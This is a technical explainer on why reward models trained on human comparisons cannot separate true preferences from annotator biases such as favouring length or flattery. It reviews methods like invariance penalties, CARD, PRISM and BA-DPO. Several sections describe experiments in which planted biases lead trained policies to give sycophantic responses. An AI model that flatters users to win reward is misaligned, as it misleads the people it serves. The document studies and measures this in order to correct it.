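# Identifying true preferences in reward models from varied annotators, prompt domains and edited responses

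## Why comparisons alone cannot separate preference from bias

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people choose, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or usefulness, because a person can often pick the better of two answers without being able to define what makes it better. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One response proposes a polite apology with a reason and a new date, and the other tells the student to say only that they were busy. An annotator who picks the apology has supplied one comparison,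 meaning one annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt.

Annotators' choices between responses mix what people value with habits the developer would rather not pass on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point to reward models that favour long responses regardless of quality, and to annotators who unintentionally favour responses that flatter them. One family of methods tries to separate preference from bias by assuming that the preference stays the same while the bias changes across groups of annotators, kinds of prompt, or a response and its edited copy. These methods need such an assumption because of how reward models learn.

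### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a picture of the annotator as someone who perceives each score with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the chance that one perceived score exceeds the other is exactly the σ above.

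Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, the developer minimises the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))].

Developers often start with a language model that can already follow instructions, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the modified model to reduce this loss.

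Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding any function of the prompt alone to r leaves every probability unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that the loss therefore has no unique minimiser until someone fixes the score of a reference response. Apart from this constant, the choice probabilities determine the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, invert the formula to obtain r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = σ⁻¹(P), where P is the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂. According to a survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), chains of comparisons must also link all the items.

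The leftover constant for each prompt is harmless. Policy training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt scales all these values by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training the policy directly from comparisons, therefore treats rewards that differ only by such a constant as equivalent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the application. Ambiguity about bias does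 not meet this condition, because rewards that fit the comparisons equally well but separate preference from bias differently can lead to different policies.

### Adding a bias to the score

The intended reward, r*(x,y), is the scoring of responses that the designer wants to recover, free of annotator bias. Annotator bias, b(x,y), is a systematic pull towards a response feature that is not part of the intended reward. An annotator acts on the sum of the two, which Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, call the perceived reward. With f for that sum,

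P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(f(x,y₁) − f(x,y₂)), where f = r* + b,

f = (r* + h) + (b − h), for any function h(x,y).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with f in place of r, so training recovers f up to a constant per prompt. But adding any h to the reward and subtracting it from the bias leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same probabilities therefore fit both annotators who have no bias and whose preference is f (h = b) and annotators for whom everything is bias (h = −r*).

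Suppose, for example, that responses differ only in accuracy a and length s, that the intended reward puts a weight of 1.5 on accuracy, and that nobody has a bias about accuracy. Let w be the weight that the intended reward puts on length, which need not be zero, since a longer answer may cover more of the question. An annotator pool is a group of people, or of models that serve as judges, whose comparisons the developer collects together. Let v_A be the extra weight that bias leads pool A to put on length. Pool A then chooses according to 1.5a + (w + v_A)s. Suppose we infer from its choices that the total weight on length, w + v_A, is 1.2. This total is the same whether w is 1.2 and the annotators are unbiased, w is 0 and v_A is 1.2, or w is 0.5 and v_A is 0.7.

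Whether the pool's choices are usually right depends on which of these is true. Suppose one response is more accurate by one unit and the other is longer by two units. Pool A acts on a difference of 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 and picks the longer response 71% of the time. The pool is usually right if w is 1.2, because the longer response is then better by 0.9, but usually wrong if w is 0, because the more accurate response is then better by 1.5. A policy amplifies the mistake. Ferrara and colleagues derive that adding a bias of c to the reward for a feature multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with that feature, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). With c = 1.2 and β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about eleven for each extra unit of length.

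Some biases make comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model badly, but others fit it exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that b is small. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators whose attention varies from pair to pair, so that a large difference in quality can have little effect on their choices. The log odds of such choices may not sum to zero around a cycle of three or more items, and then no set of scores can reproduce them. Xing looked for this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. Over 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, which was enough to reject every possible scoring of the models at the 1% level. Xing also shows that a bias toward familiar formats or concise answers fits the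 Bradley–Terry model exactly, because it depends only on the response itself and so cancels around every cycle.

### Identification and estimation error

This is a problem of identification, a term from econometrics. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the population from which the data come. The answer does not depend on sample size. If we would not know it, no estimator can converge to the true value as the sample grows.

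Estimation error is a separate problem that comes from having a finite sample. Suppose the developer gives pool A pairs of equally accurate responses that differ by one unit of length, and the annotators pick the longer one 77% of the time. From 100 such comparisons the developer can estimate the total weight of 1.2 with a standard error of about 0.24, and from 10,000 with a standard error of about 0.024. More comparisons make the estimate of the total more precise, but they give no information about how it divides between w and v_A.

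Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish error that more data or a larger model reduces from error caused by spurious correlations in the data, which neither removes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts random mistakes, which neural networks can tolerate in large numbers, with shifts that push choices in a consistent direction, which the reward model is likely to learn. Xing extends the point to Bayesian priors. A prior will produce some split between reward and bias, but the choices fix only their sum, so whoever wrote the prior determines the split.

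Even the sum f can be identified from comparisons only under certain conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that no hidden trait of the annotators influence both the responses they see and the ones they like. Their example is medical experts who write their own specialised prompts, receive answers full of jargon, and also prefer jargon. They also require overlap, which means that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data. If the accurate responses were always the long ones, pool A's weights of 1.5 and 1.2 could not be estimated separately. A developer can largely meet both conditions by assigning prompts at random and varying the responses, but the reward this identifies is the one annotators act on, which still includes their bias.

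### What an agent wants and how it errs

The same gap exists for behaviour of any kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows what an agent does in every situation. They describe the agent by a reward and a planner, a function that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Comparisons are a special case in which, for any candidate reward r, adding the bias b = f − r reproduces every choice, even if r is the intended reward with its sign reversed.

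Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity would not rule out such explanations, even if they seem contrived. An agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed routine is about as simple an explanation as any that fits. So is an agent that greedily pursues a reward of 1 for whatever it happens to do. And for any sensible account of a person's aims and errors, reversing the sign of both reward and planner gives an account of about the same complexity with the opposite aims. These results depend on measuring complexity in a reasonable programming language. The further claim that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. They conclude that somebody has to supply normative assumptions that no observation can provide, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

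Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that choices alone can fail to reveal whether a user is biased. In their setting, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, but perceives them with a fixed distortion, registering a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time looks like one that succeeds 60% of the time. An unbiased user in a world where the rate really is 60% makes the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only choices does no better than guessing which user is biased, however long the record. Changing the conditions can help the observer distinguish some biases. If the observer forces a run of failures, an unbiased user gives the option up, while a user with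 strong enough confirmation bias tends to stay with it, because they discount bad news about an option they already believe is good. The same test cannot detect the fixed distortion when v = 0, so the change of conditions has to suit the bias.

### Holding the preference fixed while the bias changes

Methods that rely on varied data build on this idea of changing the conditions. An environment is a source of comparisons with its own conditions, such as an annotator pool or a kind of prompt. In environment e,

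P_e(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ([r*(x,y₁) + b_e(x,y₁)] − [r*(x,y₂) + b_e(x,y₂)]).

The bias b_e carries the label of its environment and the intended reward r* does not. That missing label is the whole assumption, and it comes in three versions:

- With annotator pools, different groups judge by the same intended reward and differ only in their biases.
- With prompt domains, the environments are kinds of prompt, such as summarising and creative writing, and the same features earn the same intended reward in each.
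- With edited pairs, someone rewrites a response so that only a chosen feature changes, and the designer takes the original and the copy to be equally good.

Assuming that every environment shares the same r* is not enough to identify it. Training in environment e recovers only the sum of r* and that environment's bias, written f_e. For any candidate reward r, setting the biases to b_e = f_e − r reproduces every choice in every environment, just as it did with a single environment. Subtracting one environment's scores from another's cancels r* and shows how far the two biases differ, but it also cancels any bias that all the environments share. To identify r*, the designer must also assume something about the biases, for instance that one particular pool has none.

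Suppose a second pool in the example, pool B, judges the same prompts by the same intended reward. Accuracy again has a weight of 1.5, but pool B's choices show a total weight on length of only 0.4. Pool B picks the accurate response over one that is two units longer 67% of the time, whereas pool A picked the longer one 71% of the time. Pool B is the more careful group if length is worth nothing, but if the designer values length at 1.2, pool A is unbiased and pool B undervalues length by 0.8.

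## Making the reward independent of a named feature

The simplest way to divide a total weight between preference and bias is to decide the split in advance. In the running example, a designer who declares that length should never count sets w to 0, so all of pool A's 1.2 weight on length is bias. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts choices in the training data but is not part of the intended reward. The declaration is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

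If each response were a list of measured features, the designer could fit the weights on accuracy and length together, obtain 1.5 and 1.2, and delete the length term. But a reward model takes text as input, and its score can depend on length through many cues that nobody has listed, such as the number of paragraphs or a summary at the end. The designer therefore needs a way to state that the whole score must not depend on length, and a way to train a model that meets that condition.

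### Counterfactual invariance

The usual definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They start from stress tests, in which a developer changes a detail that should not matter, such as the cuisine named in a restaurant review, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Let Z be the named feature and X the text. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been set to z and all else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

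f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. For a reward model, X is a prompt together with a response. Invariance to length means that a response would keep its score if it had been longer or shorter.

A change to Z includes all of its effects on the text. Veitch and colleagues define the part of the text that Z does not influence, here called the unaffected part, and show that a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on this part alone. An invariant score therefore ignores everything that Z influences, including things that readers value. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed product review, and the detail makes it more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to the reviewer's sentiment cannot use that detail, even if it is informative in every setting. Similarly, if a longer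 answer covers more of the question, a designer who treats length as spurious and makes the score invariant to it also prevents the score from rewarding the extra coverage.

Nobody can check the definition of invariance directly, because it refers to texts that do not exist. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into the one that would have been written at length 50. The methods in this section instead rely on a statistical consequence of invariance that a developer can measure in ordinary data. They need only one environment, unlike invariant risk minimisation, which compares several.

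### Which independence follows from invariance

This implies a form of independence between the score and the named feature, but which form depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues work this out from causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

Suppose that the text X causes the label Y. In the paper's example, Y is readers' votes on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes may also share a cause. Books, for instance, may attract both cheerful reviews and buyers who vote generously. The part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect is connected to sentiment only through the votes. Because the votes are an effect of both, the two remain independent unless the data is grouped by votes. An invariant score must therefore be independent of Z across the whole dataset, written f(X) ⊥ Z.

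Now suppose that the label causes the text. For example, a film reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to match, and Z is the genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to everything, rating and genre are associated. The rating shapes the part of the text that genre doesn't affect, so that part is associated with genre too, but not among reviews with the same rating. An invariant score must then be independent of Z within each value of the label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The same condition applies when the text causes the label but the association with Z comes from data selection, provided that the parts of the text that Z influences carry no further information about the label.

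The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", a case where the label causes the text. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. Penalizing violations of f(X) ⊥ Z, the wrong condition here, made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps. In another test, they planted a marker in common words such as "the" and measured how often predictions flipped when they changed it. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced flips to 1.4%, while the mismatched penalty got no lower than 2.8% and greatly reduced accuracy when it was strong. The developer has to know how the data arose to choose the right condition, and Veitch and colleagues treat this as outside domain knowledge.

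### A penalty for reward models

Wang and colleagues apply the idea to reward models. Their causal graph contains the named feature Z, the prompt and response T, the true reward R, and the label L, which records which response the annotator chose. Z influences T, T determines R, and R influences L. An arrow directly from Z to L represents annotator bias, the b of the previous section. Z and the part of T it does not affect are connected only through their common effect L, so an invariant model's reward must be independent of Z across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues describe this condition as only necessary for invariance, but hope it will guide training towards an invariant model.

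They enforce the condition in three steps:

1. Sort the responses into M bins by the value of the feature. For length they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins.
2. For every pair of bins, measure how far the distributions of scores differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure searches a class of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two groups, and returns the squared difference. With a suitable choice of class it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it detects differences in spread as well as in average.
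3. Add the total to the ordinary loss L(r) and train on

L(r) + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)),

where P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over all pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary reward model. As λ grows, the model gives up accuracy in predicting choices in order to make the distributions match.

Wang and colleagues call this the unconditional variant. Their conditional variant applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses, which corresponds to independence given the label.

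### Tests on planted and natural biases

To test for flattery, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the training data. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative, correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen response with 80% probability and before the rejected response with 20% probability. They trained reward models on these comparisons, trained a policy on each reward model, and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses counted as sycophantic on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional variant lowered this figure to 62.64%, and the conditional variant lowered it to 19.78%.

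The conditional variant suits this dataset because Wang and colleagues added the phrase after fixing which response was chosen, so the label causes the feature. Suppose every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, whether or not it contains the phrase. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are chosen, so their average score is 0.8, while the average without the phrase is 0.2. The unconditional penalty is nonzero because of this gap. The conditional penalty is zero because the score doesn't vary within the chosen responses or within the rejected ones.

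The measure is also strict, because a prompt counts only if all 50 responses are sycophantic. If a policy had a 95% chance of using the phrase in each response, independently of the others, only about 8% of prompts would count. The reward models differ greatly on this measure, but the phrase may still be common in responses from the best of the three policies.

Wang and colleagues also filtered review data so that positive reviews were linked to a concept, such as food in Yelp restaurant reviews, and then trained models on it to classify reviews as positive or negative. They measured accuracy and a bias score, which is positive if a model tends to answer "positive" when the concept appears, negative if it tends to answer "negative", and near zero if the concept makes no difference. The table gives the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept and the size of the bias score, each averaged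 over three concepts.

| Reviews | Ordinary model | Conditional variant | Unconditional variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, bias 13.9 | 98.6%, bias 0.6 | 97.7%, bias 3.8 |
| IMDB (films) | 73.9%, bias 18.2 | 57.6%, bias 6.2 | 88.0%, bias 11.7 |
| Amazon (shoes) | 67.0%, bias 9.9 | 82.4%, bias 1.8 | 65.3%, bias 2.3 |

On IMDB, the conditional variant had the least bias, but its accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. On IMDB reviews without the concept, it scored 60.6%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary model, while the unconditional variant gained accuracy. The conditional variant's accuracies are not far above the 50% that random guessing would achieve with no bias, so a low bias score is weak evidence unless the model also stays accurate. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work.

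The unconditional variant also did better in a test of discrimination by age, gender and race, where a lower score means that these attributes affect decisions less. The average score was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional variant and 0.058 with the unconditional one. No variant was best in every case, which is to be expected if the right condition depends on how each dataset was produced.

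### Independence is not invariance

Even the condition chosen using a causal graph can rule out the intended reward. Suppose that accuracy a and length s each follow a standard normal distribution across responses, and that they have a correlation of 0.5 because of a common cause, such as the effort put into an answer. Effort makes an answer both more accurate and longer, but padding an answer does not make it more accurate. Let the intended reward be r* = a.

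This reward is counterfactually invariant to length, because changing s while holding a fixed leaves it unchanged. But it is not independent of length. Long responses earn a higher reward on average because they are more accurate on average. Now consider the score a − 0.5s. Its covariance with length is

Cov(a − 0.5s, s) = 0.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 0,

and for jointly normal variables a covariance of zero implies independence. This score passes the test that the intended reward fails, yet it deducts half a point for every unit of length.

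The deduction replaces a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones. The score a − 0.5s has a correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy, so it misorders one in six random pairs of responses. If a developer trains a policy on this score with β = 0.5, the formula from Ferrara and colleagues implies that each extra unit of length multiplies the odds of a response by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

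The annotators don't affect the size of this deduction. A score of the form αa + γs has a covariance of 0.5α + γ with length, so strict independence requires γ = −0.5α. Pools A and B put total weights of 1.2 and 0.4 on length, but with a strong enough penalty both would produce the same ranking of responses. The weight on length would come entirely from the correlation between length and accuracy in the collected responses. With a correlation of 0.2, the deduction would be 0.2 per unit of accuracy weight. The method would recover the intended reward only if the correlation were zero.

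Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results assume that the unaffected part of the text is independent of Z, and they note that the method discards too much information when the two share a cause. The assumption is doubtful for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another way of removing length bias, notes that people often favour detailed responses, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for length outright. The length experiment by Wang and colleagues is ambiguous for the same reason. As they increased λ, their reward models ranked shorter responses higher, which they read as reduced length bias, but a model that had begun to penalise length would produce the same pattern. Their policies also beat the starting model more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty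 did, which suggests that the method was useful but not that the score was invariant to length.

A more careful test could tell the two scores apart if the developer had recorded the common cause. A valid adjustment set is a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the feature and the score. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that an invariant score must be independent of the feature within groups that share the same values of these variables. In the example, effort is such a variable. Among answers that took the same effort, accuracy is unrelated to length, so a passes and a − 0.5s fails. But the developer would have to identify and measure every common cause.

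A score can pass the right test without being invariant to the feature. Suppose that every score is either 0 or 1, and that lengthening a response would raise its score from 0 to 1 for half of all responses and lower it from 1 to 0 for the other half. If length is assigned at random, half of the short responses and half of the long ones score 1. The score is then independent of length, even though changing any response's length would change its score. Fawkes and Evans use a similar binary example to show that the same observed data can fit any degree of invariance, from none to complete. They then prove in general that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a score would stay the same if the feature changed.

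They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant to a feature only if the feature influences none of the function's inputs. If changing a response's length altered all its other features, only a constant score would be invariant to length. These results concern what the data can guarantee. In practice, Veitch and colleagues did find that the matching penalty made classifiers less sensitive to edits, though they could confirm this only by making the edits.

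### Recovering the features that do not vary with a stand-in

A penalty on the score doesn't guarantee which features the model uses. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) aim for such a guarantee by first recovering the good features from the text and then training the reward model on those alone.

The method assumes that a set of hidden variables generates each prompt and response through an invertible function, so all of the variables can be recovered from the text. The developer also observes a stand-in S for the spurious feature, such as the length of the response or the presence of a flattering phrase. Write C for the hidden variables that are independent of S and D for those that depend on it. The aim is to learn a representation Ĉ that is an invertible function of C, and so contains all the information in C and none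 from D. Ĉ doesn't need to separate the individual variables in C, because a reward model can use any invertible function of them.

Their Theorem 1 states that the distribution of texts and stand-ins identifies C in this sense under a variability condition. Every set of values of (C, D) that has nonzero probability and is not simply a restriction on C must have different probabilities under at least two values of S. Loosely, the probability of every event that involves the spurious variables must change with S.

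The developer fits a model that reproduces the data and in which Ĉ is independent of S, so the probability that Ĉ falls in any given region is the same for every value of S. If Ĉ depended on D, some region of Ĉ would correspond to a set of hidden values that involves D. By the variability condition, the probability of that set would change with S, which contradicts the independence. So Ĉ depends on C alone. Since the full map between the true and learned variables is invertible, Ĉ is an invertible function of C.

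The condition is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose that S takes two values and that D is a single normal variable with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 under one value of S and 1 under the other. The probability that D lies more than one unit from ½ is about 37.5% under both values, so the condition fails. The whole distribution of the distance |D − ½| is also the same under both. If C is a single variable unrelated to D, a model could therefore learn Ĉ = C + |D − ½|, which is independent of S and fits the data perfectly but still carries information about the spurious variable. The condition is hardest to meet when S has only two values, because only one pair of distributions can differ. Ng and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that their theorem can apply with two values, where an earlier result needed at least 2n + 1 for n spurious variables.

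Their practical method, CARD (short for Causal Reward Disentanglement), has two stages. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each text into a few variables and a decoder reconstructs the text from them. The encoder produces two groups of variables, Ĉ and D̂. The training loss combines three terms:

- a reconstruction term, which rewards the decoder for reproducing the text;
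- a term that keeps the encoded variables close to a learned distribution in which only D̂ may vary with S;
- a penalty on statistical dependence between Ĉ and S, which in theory is unnecessary with unlimited data but improved results in practice.

The second stage trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that receives only Ĉ.

Ng and colleagues checked how well the true and learned good variables predicted each other on artificial data with a two-valued stand-in. The average R² was 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect prediction in both directions. They attribute the shortfall to imperfect optimisation and limited samples, but a failure of the variability condition could also contribute.

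They then adapted the flattery and shoe-review tests of Wang and colleagues. The training data again linked the spurious feature to the chosen responses, and the test sets weakened or reversed that link to different degrees. The table shows each model's accuracy on the test set where it did worst.

| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
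| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only trained model that beat random scores on both tests, but it still ordered well over a third of pairs wrongly on its worst test sets. All the trained models were small networks built on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the comparison does not show how the methods would rank on large reward models. Ng and colleagues also trained one reward model on Ĉ and another on D̂, using the shoe reviews. As intended, the model trained on Ĉ had a higher worst-case accuracy (0.60 versus 0.53) and a lower average bias score (0.15 versus 0.40), although the gap in accuracy was modest.

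Theorem 1 does not solve the problem in the correlation example, because Ng and colleagues define the good variables as the ones independent of the stand-in. If the stand-in is length and accuracy is correlated with length, accuracy belongs to D by definition, and a perfect application of the method would withhold it from the reward model. The definition is safe if nothing influences both the stand-in and the qualities that the designer values. Otherwise, the features that the theorem guarantees to recover may leave out part of the intended reward. Ng and colleagues also prove a second theorem that relies on differences between annotators instead of a stand-in.

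### Splitting the representation and penalising several features

A developer may not know which spurious features to name. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a design that doesn't require naming any. An encoder splits a language model's internal representation of each response into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal. A reward head computes the score from the causal part alone, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second head is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which prevents the model from discarding information.

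This design sorts features by whether they help predict choices, and annotator bias also helps predict them. Pool A's choices depend on length, so information about length is useful to the causal part, whether the weight on length comes from preference or from bias. Without a named feature or a second environment, nothing in the training objective can distinguish r* from f.

The model nevertheless lost little accuracy when the training data contained a planted bias. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase in front of 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then tested on pairs where the phrase appeared at the same rate in both. Compared with training on clean data, the planted phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source by 11.4 percentage points, and their model's by 1.7. The sorting of features cannot explain this result,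 because the phrase did predict choices in training. The limit on information in the causal part may have helped, but it could equally remove a subtle quality that people value. On clean data, their model's average accuracy across mathematics and dialogue tests was 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than that of the best competing method.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, return to named features but handle several at once. They treat changes such as lengthening a response or altering its tone as a mathematical group of transformations, and start from group-invariant kernels. A kernel measures the similarity between two responses, and a group-invariant one averages over all the transformations so that none of them changes the similarity. Computing this average exactly is impractical, so their method, PRISM, instead gives each response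 a value for every named feature. It uses simple rules for length and variety of vocabulary, and a language model's ratings for qualities such as sycophancy.

PRISM subtracts a similarity term from the difference between the two responses' scores in the ordinary loss. When the responses have similar named features, the model must separate their scores by a wider margin to achieve the same loss, which encourages it to find other differences between them. PRISM also adds a penalty on the squared correlation between the score and each named feature within a training batch. Zero correlation is a weaker requirement than independence, since a score can rise and then fall with length and still be uncorrelated with it.

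Ye and colleagues report that PRISM averaged 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 87.0 for the best competing method on the same base model. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, PRISM averaged 71.0 and the next best model 70.1. On the hardest level of that test, PRISM scored 46.9, while another model in the comparison scored 53.0. The choice of features also matters a great deal. The ratings that Ye and colleagues extract include creativity and helpfulness, and penalizing correlation with helpfulness would push the score away from something most designers want.

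The PRISM paper presents it as a success that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. Near-zero correlation is the right outcome if quality is unrelated to those features in the test data. In the correlation example, however, the intended reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so a reward model with a correlation of zero would be wrong.

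## What several annotator pools determine

In the running example, pools A and B put total weights of 1.2 and 0.4 on length. Each total is the sum of the intended weight w and the pool's own bias. Ferrara and colleagues work out how much we can learn from such a disagreement. Their method, BA-DPO (Bias-Adjusted Direct Preference Optimization), estimates a separate bias for each annotator while it trains the policy.

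### One bias per annotator

The developer first declares an attribute that should not influence the policy, such as Markdown formatting. Let δ(x,y) be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Annotator k has a bias of θ_k towards the attribute and chooses according to

P_k(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂) + θ_k[δ(x,y₁) − δ(x,y₂)]).

This is the earlier model of environments, with one annotator per environment and b_k(x,y) = θ_k δ(x,y). The bias can vary in strength between annotators and can be negative, but it can depend only on the declared attribute. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the bias terms cancel and the choice depends only on the intended reward. If exactly one response has it, which Ferrara and colleagues call a cross-group comparison, the bias shifts the log odds by θ_k. The attribute can also be continuous, like length in the running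 example, and a developer can declare several attributes.

BA-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons and treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of a response, up to a constant per prompt. The winner's lead over the loser is then

u = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Ordinary DPO minimises −E[log σ(u)]. BA-DPO adds the annotator's bias to the lead and minimises

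−E[log σ(u + θ_k(δ_w − δ_l))]

over the policy and the biases together, where δ_w and δ_l are the attribute values of the winner and the loser. With every θ_k fixed at 0, this is ordinary DPO. A developer who trains a separate reward model can use the same loss, with the difference between the two scores in place of u.

The bias term changes how much the policy learns from each comparison. A comparison's weight in the training update is the probability the model assigns to the opposite choice. At the start of training u is 0, so DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. If an annotator with a bias of 1 picks the response with the attribute, BA-DPO lowers the weight to 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice. If they pick the other response despite their bias, the weight rises to 0.73.

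### Why the average bias stays open

Ferrara and colleagues prove what the judgments determine when the reward can take any value for any response. Call two annotators linked if they judged at least one cross-group comparison in common, and call the whole group connected if a chain of links joins every two annotators. Suppose that the scores r̂ and biases θ̂ minimise the loss. In a connected group, the full set of minimisers is then

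r = r̂ + cδ + h and θ_k = θ̂_k − c for every annotator k,

where c is any number and h is any function that has the same value for both responses in every compared pair. Ordinary DPO leaves h open too, but the constant c is new. It moves value between the reward and everybody's bias at once. The proof has four steps:

1. The log odds of each judgment are a linear function of the scores and biases, and the loss is a strictly convex function of the log odds. If two minimisers implied different log odds for some judgment, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. All minimisers therefore imply the same log odds.
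2. Consider how two minimisers differ on one cross-group pair. For the log odds to stay the same, any change in the score gap between the responses must offset the change in the annotator's bias. The score gap is the same whoever judges the pair, so the biases of all its judges must change by the same amount. Call this change −c.
3. Each link carries the common change to another annotator, so in a connected group every bias changes by −c. On every cross-group pair, the score gap moves by c in favour of the response with the attribute. On all other pairs the bias terms cancel, so the gap cannot change. The new scores must therefore be r̂ + cδ + h.
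4. Conversely, adding cδ to the scores and subtracting c from every bias leaves all the log odds unchanged, so every value of c fits equally well.

The judgments identify the difference between any two annotators' biases, because it is the same for every c, but not the average bias, which can take any value. In the model, the shared bias (the part that is the same for every annotator) has the same effect on the judgments as a real preference for the attribute, so the two cannot be distinguished.

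Adding annotators does not separate the weight that the intended reward puts on the attribute from the annotators' biases towards it. With m annotators, the judgments determine m totals, each the sum of that weight and one annotator's bias. Each new annotator adds one total and one unknown bias, so there is always one more unknown than there are totals.

If the annotators fall into two sets with no chain between them, each set has its own constant, and the judgments cannot be used to compare biases across the sets. Randomly assigning comparisons usually connects all the annotators. An annotator's bias cannot be estimated if they never see a cross-group pair, and the estimate is infinite if they always pick the response with the attribute.

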